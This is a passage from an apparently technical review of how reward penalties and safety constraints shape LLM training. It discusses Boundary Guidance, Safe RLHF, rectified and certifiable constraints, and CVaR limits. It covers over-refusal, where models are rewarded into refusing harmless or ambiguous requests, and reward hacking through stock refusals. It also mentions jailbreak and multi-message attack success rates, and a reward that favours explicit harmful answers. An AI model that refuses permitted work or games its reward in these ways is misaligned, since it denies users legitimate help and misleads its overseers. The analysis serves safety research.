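Choosing the right mode gains almost 10 points on ToxicChat and almost 5 on Aegis, while choosing the wrong one loses about 5 and 11 points respectively. The label for disputed cases therefore improves accuracy only when the operator chooses the right mode. It lets an operator who knows which rules apply classify all of those cases at once, whereas a classifier with two labels has already classified them according to the average of its training data.

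The figures for responses matter most for a penalty on outputs, and the choice of mode affects them less than it affects the figures for prompts. The largest gap between modes on any of the seven response sets is 6.8 points, compared with 15.6 for prompts.

A reward could use the "controversial" label instead of the two thresholds. This would work even with peaked scores, because the classifier can assign the label with full confidence. But neither of the Qwen Team's rewards gave controversial outputs a weak penalty, so their experiments don't test this use.

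### Training the model to stay away from the threshold

The designs so far change what happens to an output near the threshold. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) introduces Boundary Guidance, which is meant to make the policy produce fewer such outputs. The method is for a model that runs behind a filter, a classifier that scores each answer and replaces it with a refusal if the score is too high.

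Their argument starts from the filter's two options. Let t be the classifier's score, where higher means more likely to be unsafe. Let U₀(t) be the average value of showing an output with that score, and U₁(t) the average value of blocking it. As t rises, showing the output gets worse (or at least no better), and blocking it gets better (or at least no worse). The best threshold τ is where the two are equal. A filter that takes the better option at every score achieves

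U(t) = max(U₀(t), U₁(t))

This value follows the falling curve to the left of the threshold τ and the rising curve to the right, so it is lowest for outputs at τ, where the system as a whole does worst.

Some numbers help to show how much this proves. Suppose the score is the true probability of harm, a harmless answer is worth 1 if shown, and an unsafe one −9. Blocking an unsafe answer is worth 0, and blocking a harmless one costs 0.5 for the annoyance of a needless refusal. Then U₀ = 1 − 10t and U₁ = −0.5 × (1 − t), which meet at a score of about 0.14:

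| Score t | Best action | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Show | 1 |
| 0.14 | Either | −0.43 |
| 0.5 | Block | −0.25 |
| 1 | Block | 0 |

The value is lowest at the threshold, as the theorem requires, but it rises much more towards 0 than towards 1. Moving an output from the threshold to a score of 0 raises the value by 1.43, while moving it to a score of 1 raises it by 0.43. If needless refusals carried no extra penalty, moving towards 1 would not raise the value. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that the value doesn't fall as the score moves away from the threshold in either direction.

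The reward that Ball and Haupt use is symmetrical:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is the score from a helpfulness reward model. The added term is 0 for an output at the threshold and rises to 0.5 for one that the classifier considers perfectly safe or certainly unsafe. They set the threshold at 0.5 for every classifier, although the theorem assumes the best possible threshold. Given the other values in the table, 0.5 would be the best threshold only if showing an unsafe answer lost 1.5 instead of 9.

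They contrast this with the usual practice of training a model to avoid the filter, which they say pushes outputs to the edge of what the filter accepts. This criticism is fair for a reward with a single cutoff, but it applies less to rewards based on the classifier's probability, where the model already gains by moving from 0.49 to 0.01.

### How Boundary Guidance performed

Ball and Haupt trained four open models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and one from Google's Gemma 2, on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model into unsafe answers), 3,000 were ordinary instructions and 880 were harmful questions. They trained with GRPO, using eight outputs per prompt and Llama Guard 2 as the classifier.

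They then ran each model behind the filter and had GPT-4.1 grade the results, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. A blocked answer automatically got 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmfulness. Besides the full reward, they tried one that left out u and one that took account of the prompt. Each cell gives helpfulness first and harmfulness second:

| Model | Before training | Full reward | Guard score only | Prompt-aware |
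|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13, 0.27 | 2.26, 0.17 | 1.40, 0.01 | 1.88, 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72, 0.19 | 2.75, 0.04 | 2.75, 0.03 | 2.48, 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63, 0.07 | 2.66, 0.04 | 2.67, 0.01 | 2.41, 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77, 0.14 | 2.71, 0.03 | 2.80, 0.05 | 2.52, 0.27 |

With the full reward, harmfulness fell in every model, including from 0.19 to 0.04 in the 7-billion-parameter model. That model's helpfulness rose from 2.72 to 2.75, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and only the 0.5B and Gemma models had clear gains in helpfulness. The February 2026 preprint claimed improvements in both safety and utility. In the ICML 2026 abstract of *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt claim only to maintain or improve utility, which fits these numbers better.

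Results differed between prompts in ways the averages don't show. On plainly harmful requests, the three larger models' helpfulness scores fell by 0.18 to 0.33 points under the full reward. The grading scale gives 3 points for "helpful alternatives" and 2 for safety advice, so some of this drop may come from refusals replacing partial answers. Some of it presumably also comes from the models giving less harmful help, which is not a drawback.

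Without the helpfulness score, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. Its helpfulness on ordinary prompts dropped from 3.14 to 1.24, where 1 means an outright refusal. Ball and Haupt suggest that the model was too small to do better. But the reward itself gives no incentive to improve, since a stock refusal gets a confident "safe" on any prompt and so earns nearly the full 0.5. The larger models may have avoided this because their normal answers to harmless prompts already scored about as well.

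Weaker classifiers also reduced helpfulness. The 7B model lost 0.89 points of helpfulness when trained with ShieldGemma, a guard with 2 billion parameters, and 0.31 points with a guard of 125 million parameters. Harmfulness fell to 0.11 and 0.14 respectively, well above the 0.03 reached with Llama Guard 2. Guard size alone can't explain the lost helpfulness, because the larger of the two weak guards caused the greater loss.

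The evidence for the method as a whole is thin. Each result comes from a single training run. Outputs stopped after 96 tokens, roughly 70 words, so the experiments show little about long answers that begin harmlessly and get worse. u was not scaled to match the other term, and when two answers' helpfulness scores differ by more than 0.5, the guard term can't change which answer earns more. This makes it hard to know how much the boundary term contributed to the full reward.

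The results also depend on which language model does the grading. Ball and Haupt used Gemini 2.5 Flash to regrade the models trained on the guard score alone. Its scores, like GPT-4.1's, showed lower harmfulness in all four models, but they also showed lower helpfulness in three. The 7B model's helpfulness fell from 3.03 to 2.79 in Gemini's scores but rose slightly in GPT-4.1's. Only the 14B model improved on both measures with both graders.

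A more basic gap is that the experiments compare the trained models with the same models before training, not with models trained simply to lower the classifier's score. They therefore show that training against this filter reduced harm, but not that staying away from the threshold works better than the usual practice the paper criticises.

### Rewarding clearly unsafe outputs

Oddly, this reward is high for obviously dangerous answers. Based on the guard score alone, detailed bomb instructions that score 0.99 get a reward of 0.49, the same as a refusal that scores 0.01. A careful partial answer that leaves the classifier unsure, with a score of 0.4, gets only 0.1. In the notation used for other rewards, this reward penalises the borderline output but not the unsafe one.

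Ball and Haupt accept this because the filter should catch the instructions. In their main experiments the problem didn't appear, and harmfulness fell in every model. This is likely because the models had all been trained to be fairly cautious, so most of their doubtful outputs probably scored below 0.5, where the nearest way to increase the reward is to become safer. A model with less safety training might start above 0.5 and move towards 1.

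The prompt-aware version of the reward openly favours explicit harmful answers to harmful requests. An output receives t − 0.5 if a classifier classifies the prompt as unsafe, and 0.5 − t otherwise. On a harmful request, a clean refusal receives about −0.5 and an explicit harmful answer about 0.5. The idea was that explicit answers would be easier to block.

The filter blocked far more responses. For the 14B model, the number rose from 33 to 305. But harmfulness after filtering also rose in three of the four models and stayed the same in the fourth. The answers that got through included cheerful tips for cheating in a maths exam. If harmful answers become nine times as common, the filter has to miss a ninth as large a share of them to keep the number that reach users constant. The share it missed did fall, either because the filter improved or because the explicit answers were easier to spot,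 but not by enough to offset the increase in harmful answers.

This kind of reward is therefore only as safe as the filter behind the model. If someone downloads an open model and runs it without the filter, nothing stops the clearly unsafe outputs. A developer may also replace the filter, a case Ball and Haupt leave to future work. Even the original filter is a risk when it is confident and wrong, as Llama Guard 2 often was in the calibration tests, because the reward favours confident scores whether or not they are correct.

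A one-sided version would avoid most of this by giving an output u + (0.5 − t) below the threshold and −L above it. An answer at 0.49 would still earn more by moving away from the threshold, but only if it became safer. A stock refusal would still earn nearly the maximum from the guard term, so u would have to be large enough to make answering worthwhile.

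## Should the penalty be fixed in advance or adjusted to meet a safety limit?

With a fixed penalty, a developer chooses the penalty first and finds out afterwards how safe the model is. The alternative is to choose how safe the model has to be and let training find the penalty. The problem is then to

maximise E[r] while keeping E[c] ≤ d

where r is the helpfulness reward, c is a *cost* that is higher for more harmful outputs, and d is the limit. (The KL term stays in the objective.) If c is 1 for an unsafe output and 0 for any other, d = 0.01 means that at most 1 percent of outputs may be unsafe. Anyone can check a limit like that by counting, whereas nobody can check whether L = 9 was the right number.

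### A multiplier that follows the limit

The standard version of this for language models is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which dates from 2023 and uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains separate models for reward and cost. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

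The team's stated goal was a cost of at most zero for every output. They considered that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Training then maximises r − λc, where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. It changes as training goes on:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − d)

With λ at 1 and the step size α at 0.04, λ rises by about 8 percent when the average cost is 2 above the limit and falls by about 8 percent when it is 2 below. The penalty therefore grows while the model's average cost is over the limit and shrinks once it drops below.

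Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.45 percent. The drop can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round also used new data and newly trained reward and cost models, and later rounds added prompts written to attack the model. A more direct test compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjusted multiplier, though Dai and colleagues didn't test any weights between 2 and 5.

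### One price for every unit of cost

Like the straight deduction, r − λc fixes the ratio between the penalties for borderline and unsafe outputs. For any λ, an output with a cost of 6 loses six times as much reward as one with a cost of 1. The cost model's scale sets that ratio, and no one chooses it directly.

The scale doesn't measure harm very well. As with other scores learned from rankings, a high cost partly reflects the model's confidence. A cost of 1 means a 73 percent chance that a person would find the output more harmful than one exactly on the boundary, and a cost of 6 means a 99.8 percent chance. Each ranking also covers only answers to the same prompt, so the data include no direct comparison between a nerve-agent recipe and a tasteless joke.

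This penalty isn't clipped at zero, so a negative cost raises the reward. With λ at 1, lowering the cost of an already safe answer from −2 to −12 raises the reward as much as 10 extra points of helpfulness.

### Safe outputs that make up for unsafe ones

Suppose a model produces ten outputs, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 6. The average is −0.3, which meets a limit of 0, so λ falls and the penalty on the unsafe output falls with it. Even if the limit were stricter, the model could lower the average by 0.9 either by reducing the unsafe output's cost from 6 to −3 or by leaving it unchanged and reducing the cost of each safe output from −1 to −2.

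Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. To prevent it, they count every negative cost as zero. The ten outputs then average 0.6 and fail. With no negative costs, the average reaches zero only if every output is safe, so a limit of zero on the average is also a limit on each output.

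Their penalty weight starts from this rectified average. At each step it rises in proportion to the average, up to a cap, and it never falls. If unsafe outputs keep appearing and training lasts long enough, the weight reaches the cap, and from then on the method applies a fixed penalty whose size someone chose.

In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch into safe and unsafe outputs. Safe ones are trained for helpfulness alone. For unsafe ones it uses

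(helpfulness signal − λ · cost signal) / (1 + λ)

The division limits the effect of a large λ. The cost signal gets 50 percent of the weight at λ = 1, 90 percent at λ = 9 and 99 percent at λ = 99. Raising λ beyond about 10 therefore does little except remove the unsafe output's remaining credit for being helpful.

Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches on two small models. The first two columns of results come from the cost model that they also used in training, while GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set of prompts:

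| Model | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| With Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| With rectified costs | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| With Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| With rectified costs | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

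The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF shows compensation clearly. Its average cost is far below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its responses are unsafe according to the same cost model. The Llama rows are also the fairer comparison, because the team trained both Llama versions themselves. For Alpaca, they used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had released. They didn't report a separate test of needless refusals.

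Another experiment started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its outputs were unsafe. Training on the ordinary average did not make the model any safer, but training on rectified costs reduced the number of unsafe outputs.

### A fixed weight on the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give up adjusting the weight. They maximise

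E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − d, 0)

with λ fixed throughout. Their cost comes from a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled examples, and runs from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe.

"Certifiable" refers to a theorem. If no reward is larger than R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The idea is that a policy exceeding the limit by more than ε incurs a penalty greater than R_max, the most reward it could have earned, while a policy within the limit incurs no penalty.

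The proof has a gap because it assumes that the best policy within the limit earns at least zero, while the theorem allows negative rewards. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, ε is 0.1, λ is 10, and every policy within the limit earns −1. A policy that earns 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15 then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than −1, so the guarantee fails. Doubling the required λ to 2R_max/ε restores the guarantee.

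Even the repaired theorem assumes that some policy can meet the limit, that training finds the best policy, and that the cost model is right. It also leaves out the KL term that Pandit and colleagues add in training. They used a λ of 20. If rewards can reach 5, the repaired bound at that value allows the average cost to exceed its limit by up to 0.5, on a scale that goes up to 1. They acknowledge that they use a moderate λ and don't calculate it from R_max.

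### Does it rectify each output?

It applies the safety limit only to the average cost. The team says the objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", and their training formula subtracts the limit from a batch's mean cost, then sets negative values to zero. The ten outputs above have an average cost of −0.3, so with a limit of 0 the penalty is zero and the unsafe output isn't corrected. Safe RLHF would still penalise that output by 6λ as long as λ stayed above zero.

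Suppose that, on the team's cost scale, clean answers score 0.05, clearly unsafe ones score 0.95, and the limit on the average is 0.4. The penalty stays off until about 39 percent of the outputs are unsafe. One grave answer in a thousand would never trigger it, however grave, because no answer can score above 1.

(The published settings actually list the limit as −0.4 and −0.5. Read literally, that would leave the penalty on permanently, because no cost is below zero, and the experiments would have tested a plain weighted sum. More likely the minus sign comes from Safe RLHF's notation, in which d is added to the average cost.)

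When the penalty is on, it lowers the reward of every output in proportion to its cost, even if that cost is below the limit. This may be why a λ of 30 worked badly. All the responses in that test ended up in the safe region, but many that had been borderline and safe became much less helpful.

The method rectifies individual outputs only after training. The team had the model generate ten responses to each prompt and picked the one with the highest r − λ · max(c − d, 0). A human expert judged 76 of the 80 chosen responses safe, compared with 49 when the team applied the same selection to Safe RLHF. This selection can't help if all ten responses are unsafe or if the cost model misses the harm.

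### What the reported results can show

The most informative experiment swaps the cost model and the training objective separately. People judged the responses to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests:

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed weight on excess | 67.5% | 62.5% |
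| Pandit and colleagues | Adjusted multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Fixed weight on excess | 91.5% | 85.5% |

Both changes helped, and a better cost model alone helped slightly more than the new objective alone. The reason the objective helped is less clear. Part of the gain may come simply from a larger penalty, since the fixed weight λ was 20, while the adjusted weights in a related test ranged from 3 to 10.

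There is also some doubt about the Safe RLHF cost model used here. On 1,000 labelled examples, Pandit and colleagues found that it classified 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. Dai and colleagues had reported 85 to 96 percent accuracy for their cost models. Different data could explain some of the gap, but a mismatch in how the scores were read could also have caused it.

Pandit and colleagues blame the rankings, arguing that comparing a safe answer with even safer ones can push its cost above zero. In their example, this happens with about five responses per prompt. But the example counts each response's safety label only once, while the formula that Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' labels in every comparison. Correcting this changes the safe answer's cost from 0.1 to −0.45.

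### The case for constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight is usually the wrong choice when a requirement is non-negotiable. They criticise the plain weighted sum, r − λc with λ chosen in advance. They explicitly exempt methods that penalise only violations, so their objection doesn't really apply to the rectified penalties above.

A small example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that on some prompt a model can either give an unsafe answer, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or refuse, with a reward and cost of 0. It starts out doing each half the time, β is 0.1, and the limit is 1 percent unsafe answers. The best policies are:

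| Fixed weight λ | Unsafe share, plain weighted sum | Unsafe share, weight on the average excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 1.46 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.7 | 0.09% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 1% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 1% |

With the plain sum, only a weight very close to 1.46 gives the requested 1 percent, so a developer who tried 1, 2 and 5 would miss it. An adjusted multiplier would settle at that weight automatically. With a weight on the excess, any value above 1.46 works equally well, which is the sound part of the argument for a fixed rectified penalty.

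Ramirez and colleagues give a real example of this difficulty. A search over fixed penalty weights took seven full training runs to make a neural network use half of its connections, while a constrained method can do it in one.

They also show that sometimes no fixed weight works. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. The right answer lies between the two ends of the range, but every weight except 1 sends the solution to one end, and a weight of 1 makes both ends equally good. This objection is weaker for an idealised policy that can set the probability of each output freely. Average reward and cost are then weighted sums of those probabilities, and with a KL term, some fixed weight gives the right answer, as 1.46 does in the table. A neural network can't set each probability freely, so the problem may return in real training.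 Multipliers don't always solve it either. In the cosine example, they reached the right answer only when the update rule damped their swings strongly enough.

The most persuasive argument for a safety limit is that it makes developers more accountable. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 percent visibly permits more unsafe outputs, while lowering the penalty L from 9 to 8 also permits more but looks like routine tuning. Publishing the break-even risk behind L would help, but that figure is the risk the model should accept on one prompt, not the overall rate at which it will produce unsafe outputs.

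A safety limit also permits unsafe answers up to that limit. In the right-hand column of the table, the model keeps giving unsafe answers 1 percent of the time however large λ is, because those answers earn reward and stay within the limit. A penalty on each unsafe output keeps pushing that share down, which a developer would want for a nerve-agent recipe. A model that meets a limit on its training data may also break it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge.

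### Limits for rare and severe outputs

Some newer work keeps the limit but applies it to a measure other than the overall average, such as *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over only the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. For the ten outputs above, the average cost is 6 for the worst tenth and 2.5 for the worst fifth, so both fail a limit of 0.

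The fraction of worst outputs being averaged has to match how rare the harm is. If only one output in a thousand has a cost of 6 and the rest have a cost of −1, the worst tenth averages −0.93 and meets the safety limit.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the trained model's whole range of costs with a reference model's. They rank both sets of costs from lowest to highest and aim for the trained model to have a lower cost at every rank. They report that its responses are less harmful than Safe RLHF's and competitively helpful.

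Their constraint is weaker than that aim. It adds up the improvements at each position where the trained model is better and requires the total to reach a minimum, but counts positions where the model is worse as zero. Suppose the reference model has nine outputs at 1 and one at 6, and the trained model has nine at −1 and one at 30. The constraint counts an average improvement of 1.8, the same as if the last output had stayed at 6. A limit on the plain average would have caught the worse output, since the average rose from 1.5 to 2.1. Chittepu and colleagues also allow unequal weights, and putting all the weight on the worst tenth would catch it too.

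None of these methods alone lets a developer decide how much worse a grave violation is than a minor one. Even with rectified costs, one output with a cost of 6 counts the same as six outputs with a cost of 1. The direct solution is to use two cost models, each with its own multiplier and its own limit, say 5 percent for minor violations and 0.01 percent for grave ones. Training then finds the equivalents of w and L separately. They may be closer than expected. In the refusal example, a weight of 1.29 holds the unsafe share to 5 percent and a weight of 1.92 holds it to 0.01 percent.

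An adjusted multiplier is hard to use for the stricter limit, though, because it depends on observed violations. If 0.01 percent of outputs are grave violations, a batch of 1,000 contains none about 90 percent of the time, and each of those batches lowers the multiplier. Averaging over many batches would reduce the swings in the multiplier but also delay its response to a new kind of harm. A fixed penalty for each violating output is more dependable for the gravest category, and the developer can still adjust the weight on minor violations, which are common enough to measure.

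## What happens when borderline outputs are penalised?

A model that loses reward for borderline outputs can learn to refuse, give vaguer answers, or give good partial answers. Researchers have mostly measured refusals, so they know much less about how often penalties make answers vague.

### Refusals, vague answers and partial answers

Extreme over-refusal is easy to spot. For example, the smallest model trained on Boundary Guidance's guard score alone refused nearly everything. Researchers find milder cases with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *XSTest* (2023), a set of such prompts, attributes the refusals it found to models reacting to particular words. One setup of Llama 2 called questions about blowing up a balloon or hammering in a tack "not meaningful" and did not answer them.

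*OR-Bench* (2024) generates test prompts automatically and on a larger scale. Its examples of requests that models should answer include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for. The second is closer to borderline, since a list of methods could also help a thief.

A refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers a model does give. If the model tells the shopkeeper that thieves use many methods and that staff should stay alert, the reply is unhelpful but doesn't count as a refusal. A penalty on borderline outputs could turn many useful answers into replies like this without changing the refusal rate.

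*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) found that models can give abstract answers that are still unsafe, so vagueness doesn't guarantee safety. It tests models on sets of prompts that keep the task the same but change the user's apparent intent. It also found that small changes in wording can change the kind of response a model gives. Some models failed to detect that a prompt called for limits, and others detected this but didn't keep to the limits.

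Good partial answers are harder to measure, because a grader has to check both what the answer leaves out and what it offers. Yuan and colleagues report that safe-completions training replaced many outright refusals with partial answers and safe alternatives. Helpfulness rose substantially, and the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. Their reward gave credit for indirect help, so the model could earn reward by offering a safe alternative.

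### A reward that favours refusing ambiguous requests

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL series, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to answer or refuse questions about pictures. A larger model had labelled each request by risk, and the team treated low- and medium-risk requests as ambiguous. The reference response to these was an answer with a short safety note.

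The team compared two main rewards, R1 and R2, which gave these scores for refusing or answering:

| Request | R1, refuse | R1, answer | R2, refuse | R2, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

R2 halves its scores in the table and adds up to 3.0 for using the same words as the reference response. Both rewards also deduct 0.01 per word, with small adjustments for repetition and very short replies.

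Under R1, refusing an ambiguous request earns 1.5 more than answering it, so the model scores highest by refusing every such request, however careful its answer would be. This happens even though R1 doesn't give a negative score for answering. The reward for refusing (f in the earlier notation) can therefore discourage borderline answers just as a penalty on them can.

These scores also count any response containing a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal, including a partial answer that says "I cannot give exact figures" and a full answer that begins with an apology.

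*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Yao and colleagues had a much larger Qwen model judge the outputs. It counted needless refusals, stock refusals, irrelevant answers and answers that were too cautious to be useful as hacking, but not appropriate refusals of risky requests. Adding ambiguous requests to both training and testing raised the hacking rate:

| Model | R1, clear requests only | R1, ambiguous added | R2, clear requests only | R2, ambiguous added |
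|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 48.1% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion parameters | 33.2% | 39.3% | 16.6% | 19.9% |

The increase may have occurred because 182 of the 512 requests in the larger test set were ambiguous and therefore harder. It doesn't show that the models got worse at clear requests. If the hacking rate on clear requests stayed the same, the smallest model's rate on ambiguous ones was about 58 percent under R1 and 40 percent under R2.

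R2 changes the score for refusing ambiguous requests from +2.0 to −0.2, but it also changes the scores for clear requests and adds the reference match. R2 reduced the smallest model's hacking rate by 17.5 points when training included ambiguous requests, and by 17.1 points when training contained only clear requests and the ambiguous scores never applied. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from something other than the penalty for refusing ambiguous requests.

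The most likely cause is the reference match. Without it, R2 would still score a 100-word answer to an ambiguous request 0.55 lower than a ten-word refusal, because of the length penalty. An answer that contains a quarter of the reference's words gains 1.5, which more than offsets that difference.

R1 encourages refusals even when every request is clear. Of the 649 clear requests in the training set, 234 were risky. Ignoring the smaller terms, refusing all 649 would earn an average of 0.12, while answering them all would earn −0.12. A model that couldn't tell risky requests from harmless ones would therefore score higher by refusing them all.

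### What larger models still got wrong

With clear requests only, R1's hacking rate fell to 18.3 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model, but the judge still scored 54.9 percent of that model's outputs lower than its outputs before reinforcement learning. With R2, the hacking rate was 11.9 percent and 26.4 percent of outputs scored lower. The average quality score fell by 0.64 points out of 10 under R1 and rose by 0.22 under R2.

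At least 36 percent of the outputs under R1 must therefore have become worse without counting as hacking. Some of these may have been vaguer answers, since the judge's quality score included specificity. The length penalty could also have made answers less detailed. Yao and colleagues don't separate these causes, so we can't tell from this figure how much vagueness came from the scores for refusing and answering.

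The judge may also have favoured R2, because it saw a reference response when grading each output and R2 had trained the models to use the words of similar references. The study used this judge instead of large-scale human grading, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may affect the reported rates.

They argue that training created new failures, because hacking was more common among outputs whose reward had risen than among outputs in general. That comparison alone doesn't prove it, since a model might have refused the same harmless question before training and later received a higher reward for refusing in fewer words. The drop in quality scores is more direct evidence of damage.

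A third reward, R3, gave credit for mentioning objects in the picture and penalised words found in neither the reference nor a list of those objects. Models of every size had higher hacking rates under R3 than under R2. The smallest model's rate rose from 27.7 to 36.7 percent when the team added ambiguous requests. A model can get this credit by naming a visible object without using it to answer the question. On a separate chart-reading task, using a vision model to check claims against the picture reduced the hacking rate from 10.0 to 8.5 percent.

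### Rewarding one stock refusal

Yao and colleagues also used an extreme reward to compare training algorithms. A response scored 5 if it was the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 if it used other wording with "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 otherwise. Responses longer than 15 words lost 0.5 for every five extra words. The reward did not depend on whether the request was risky, so the highest-scoring policy was to refuse every request with that exact sentence.

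In a comparison on models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, hacking rates were 48 to 53 percent with GRPO and 67 to 68 percent with RLOO. With DAPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates differently, the rate fell from 67.2 percent in the smallest model to 48.5 percent in the middle one and 45.5 percent in the largest.

GRPO did better partly because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which weakens unwanted incentives as well as useful penalties. If one of eight responses contains the exact refusal and the others earn −1, that response's training signal is 6 with RLOO but about 2.65 with GRPO. The smaller signal gives the KL term more influence and slows the move towards the stock refusal.

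No algorithm did well at preserving output quality on harmless requests. In the largest of these models, outputs got worse on 86.1 percent of harmless requests with RLOO and 73.9 percent with DAPO. A different algorithm may slow the effects of a bad reward, but the reward still favours refusing harmless requests.

### Stronger safety training and harmless prompts

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how adjusting a different kind of penalty affected refusals of harmless prompts. TRACE is a fine-tuning method designed to protect models against attacks spread over several messages. It trains on 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response to imitate and a harmful response to avoid. In the examples shown in the paper, the safe response is a one-line refusal.

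TRACE penalises the size of the gradient, which indicates how the model's weights should change to reduce its training loss. To approximate this penalty, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates a second gradient there, and combines it with the first. The *penalty radius* is the distance the weights move, not an amount deducted from an output's reward. In the experiment below, a larger radius also made the gradient penalty stronger.

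The team tested Llama-3.1-8B with several radii. Attack success is the average over seven kinds of multi-message attack, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Radius | Attack success | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.87% | 5.48% | 67.81% |
| 0.01 | 31.32% | 12.15% | 67.63% |
| 0.05 | 27.14% | 17.23% | 66.71% |
| 0.1 | 25.61% | 22.93% | 66.49% |
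| 0.2 | 23.63% | 47.52% | 66.16% |

The first reduction in attack success added relatively few needless refusals. Compared with the original model, a radius of 0.01 roughly halved attack success and raised needless refusals by about 7 points. Increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced attack success by only 2 more points but raised needless refusals by almost 25 points.

A larger penalty doesn't always mean more safety. With no gradient penalty, attack success was lower still, at 20.89 percent, but MMLU accuracy fell to 65.42 percent. Li and colleagues don't report the XSTest refusal rate for that version. They also measured refusals in only one model, so the same radius may not cause as many refusals in another.

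These results show why a developer should measure needless refusals while adjusting safety training, though they don't give a value for w. As the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.2, refusals of safe prompts almost quadrupled, but MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. MMLU scores the probabilities the model gives to fixed choices, so the model has no opportunity to write a refusal.

One conversation in the study also shows how a partial answer can fail. The user had been working towards ways to make a roommate miserable. The model began a list of subtle ways to annoy someone, mentioned sarcasm and passive-aggressive behaviour, and then wrote a refusal in place of the second item. The user got some unsuitable advice and no constructive alternative.

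### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

A model may refuse a harmless request because it identifies a dangerous interpretation without working out whether that interpretation applies. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, to explore dangerous interpretations in its reasoning before giving a safe answer.

On harmful prompts, SEAR's reasoning receives a reward of up to 0.3 for containing harmful material, and its final answer receives up to 1 for being safe. The first reward is capped to avoid encouraging extremely harmful reasoning. On harmless prompts, the model is rewarded for helpfulness.

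When the researchers added the two safety-related rewards together and applied the total to the whole output, the model soon learned to answer safely, but its reasoning kept getting more harmful. The problem also spread to harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. When they trained only on outputs whose answers weren't yet fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful but explored too little.

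SEAR's final version calculates GRPO's training signals separately for the reasoning and the answer, so a reward for considering a dangerous interpretation doesn't directly reinforce a dangerous answer. The reward for a safe answer also doesn't directly discourage the reasoning before it.

The researchers measured resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless prompts, then combined the two into a score from 0 to 1. SEAR scored 0.930. A model rewarded only for the safety and helpfulness of its answers scored 0.892, and one that received the combined reward on the whole output scored 0.910. The researchers made each model by averaging the weights of four training runs.

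The combined score can hide the balance between safety and refusal because it is a quadratic mean, which is higher for uneven results than for even ones with the same average. A model with 100 percent safety and 80 percent compliance gets about 0.906, while one with 90 percent for each gets 0.900. The compliance measure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, so it can't show whether SEAR gives better partial answers or vaguer ones.

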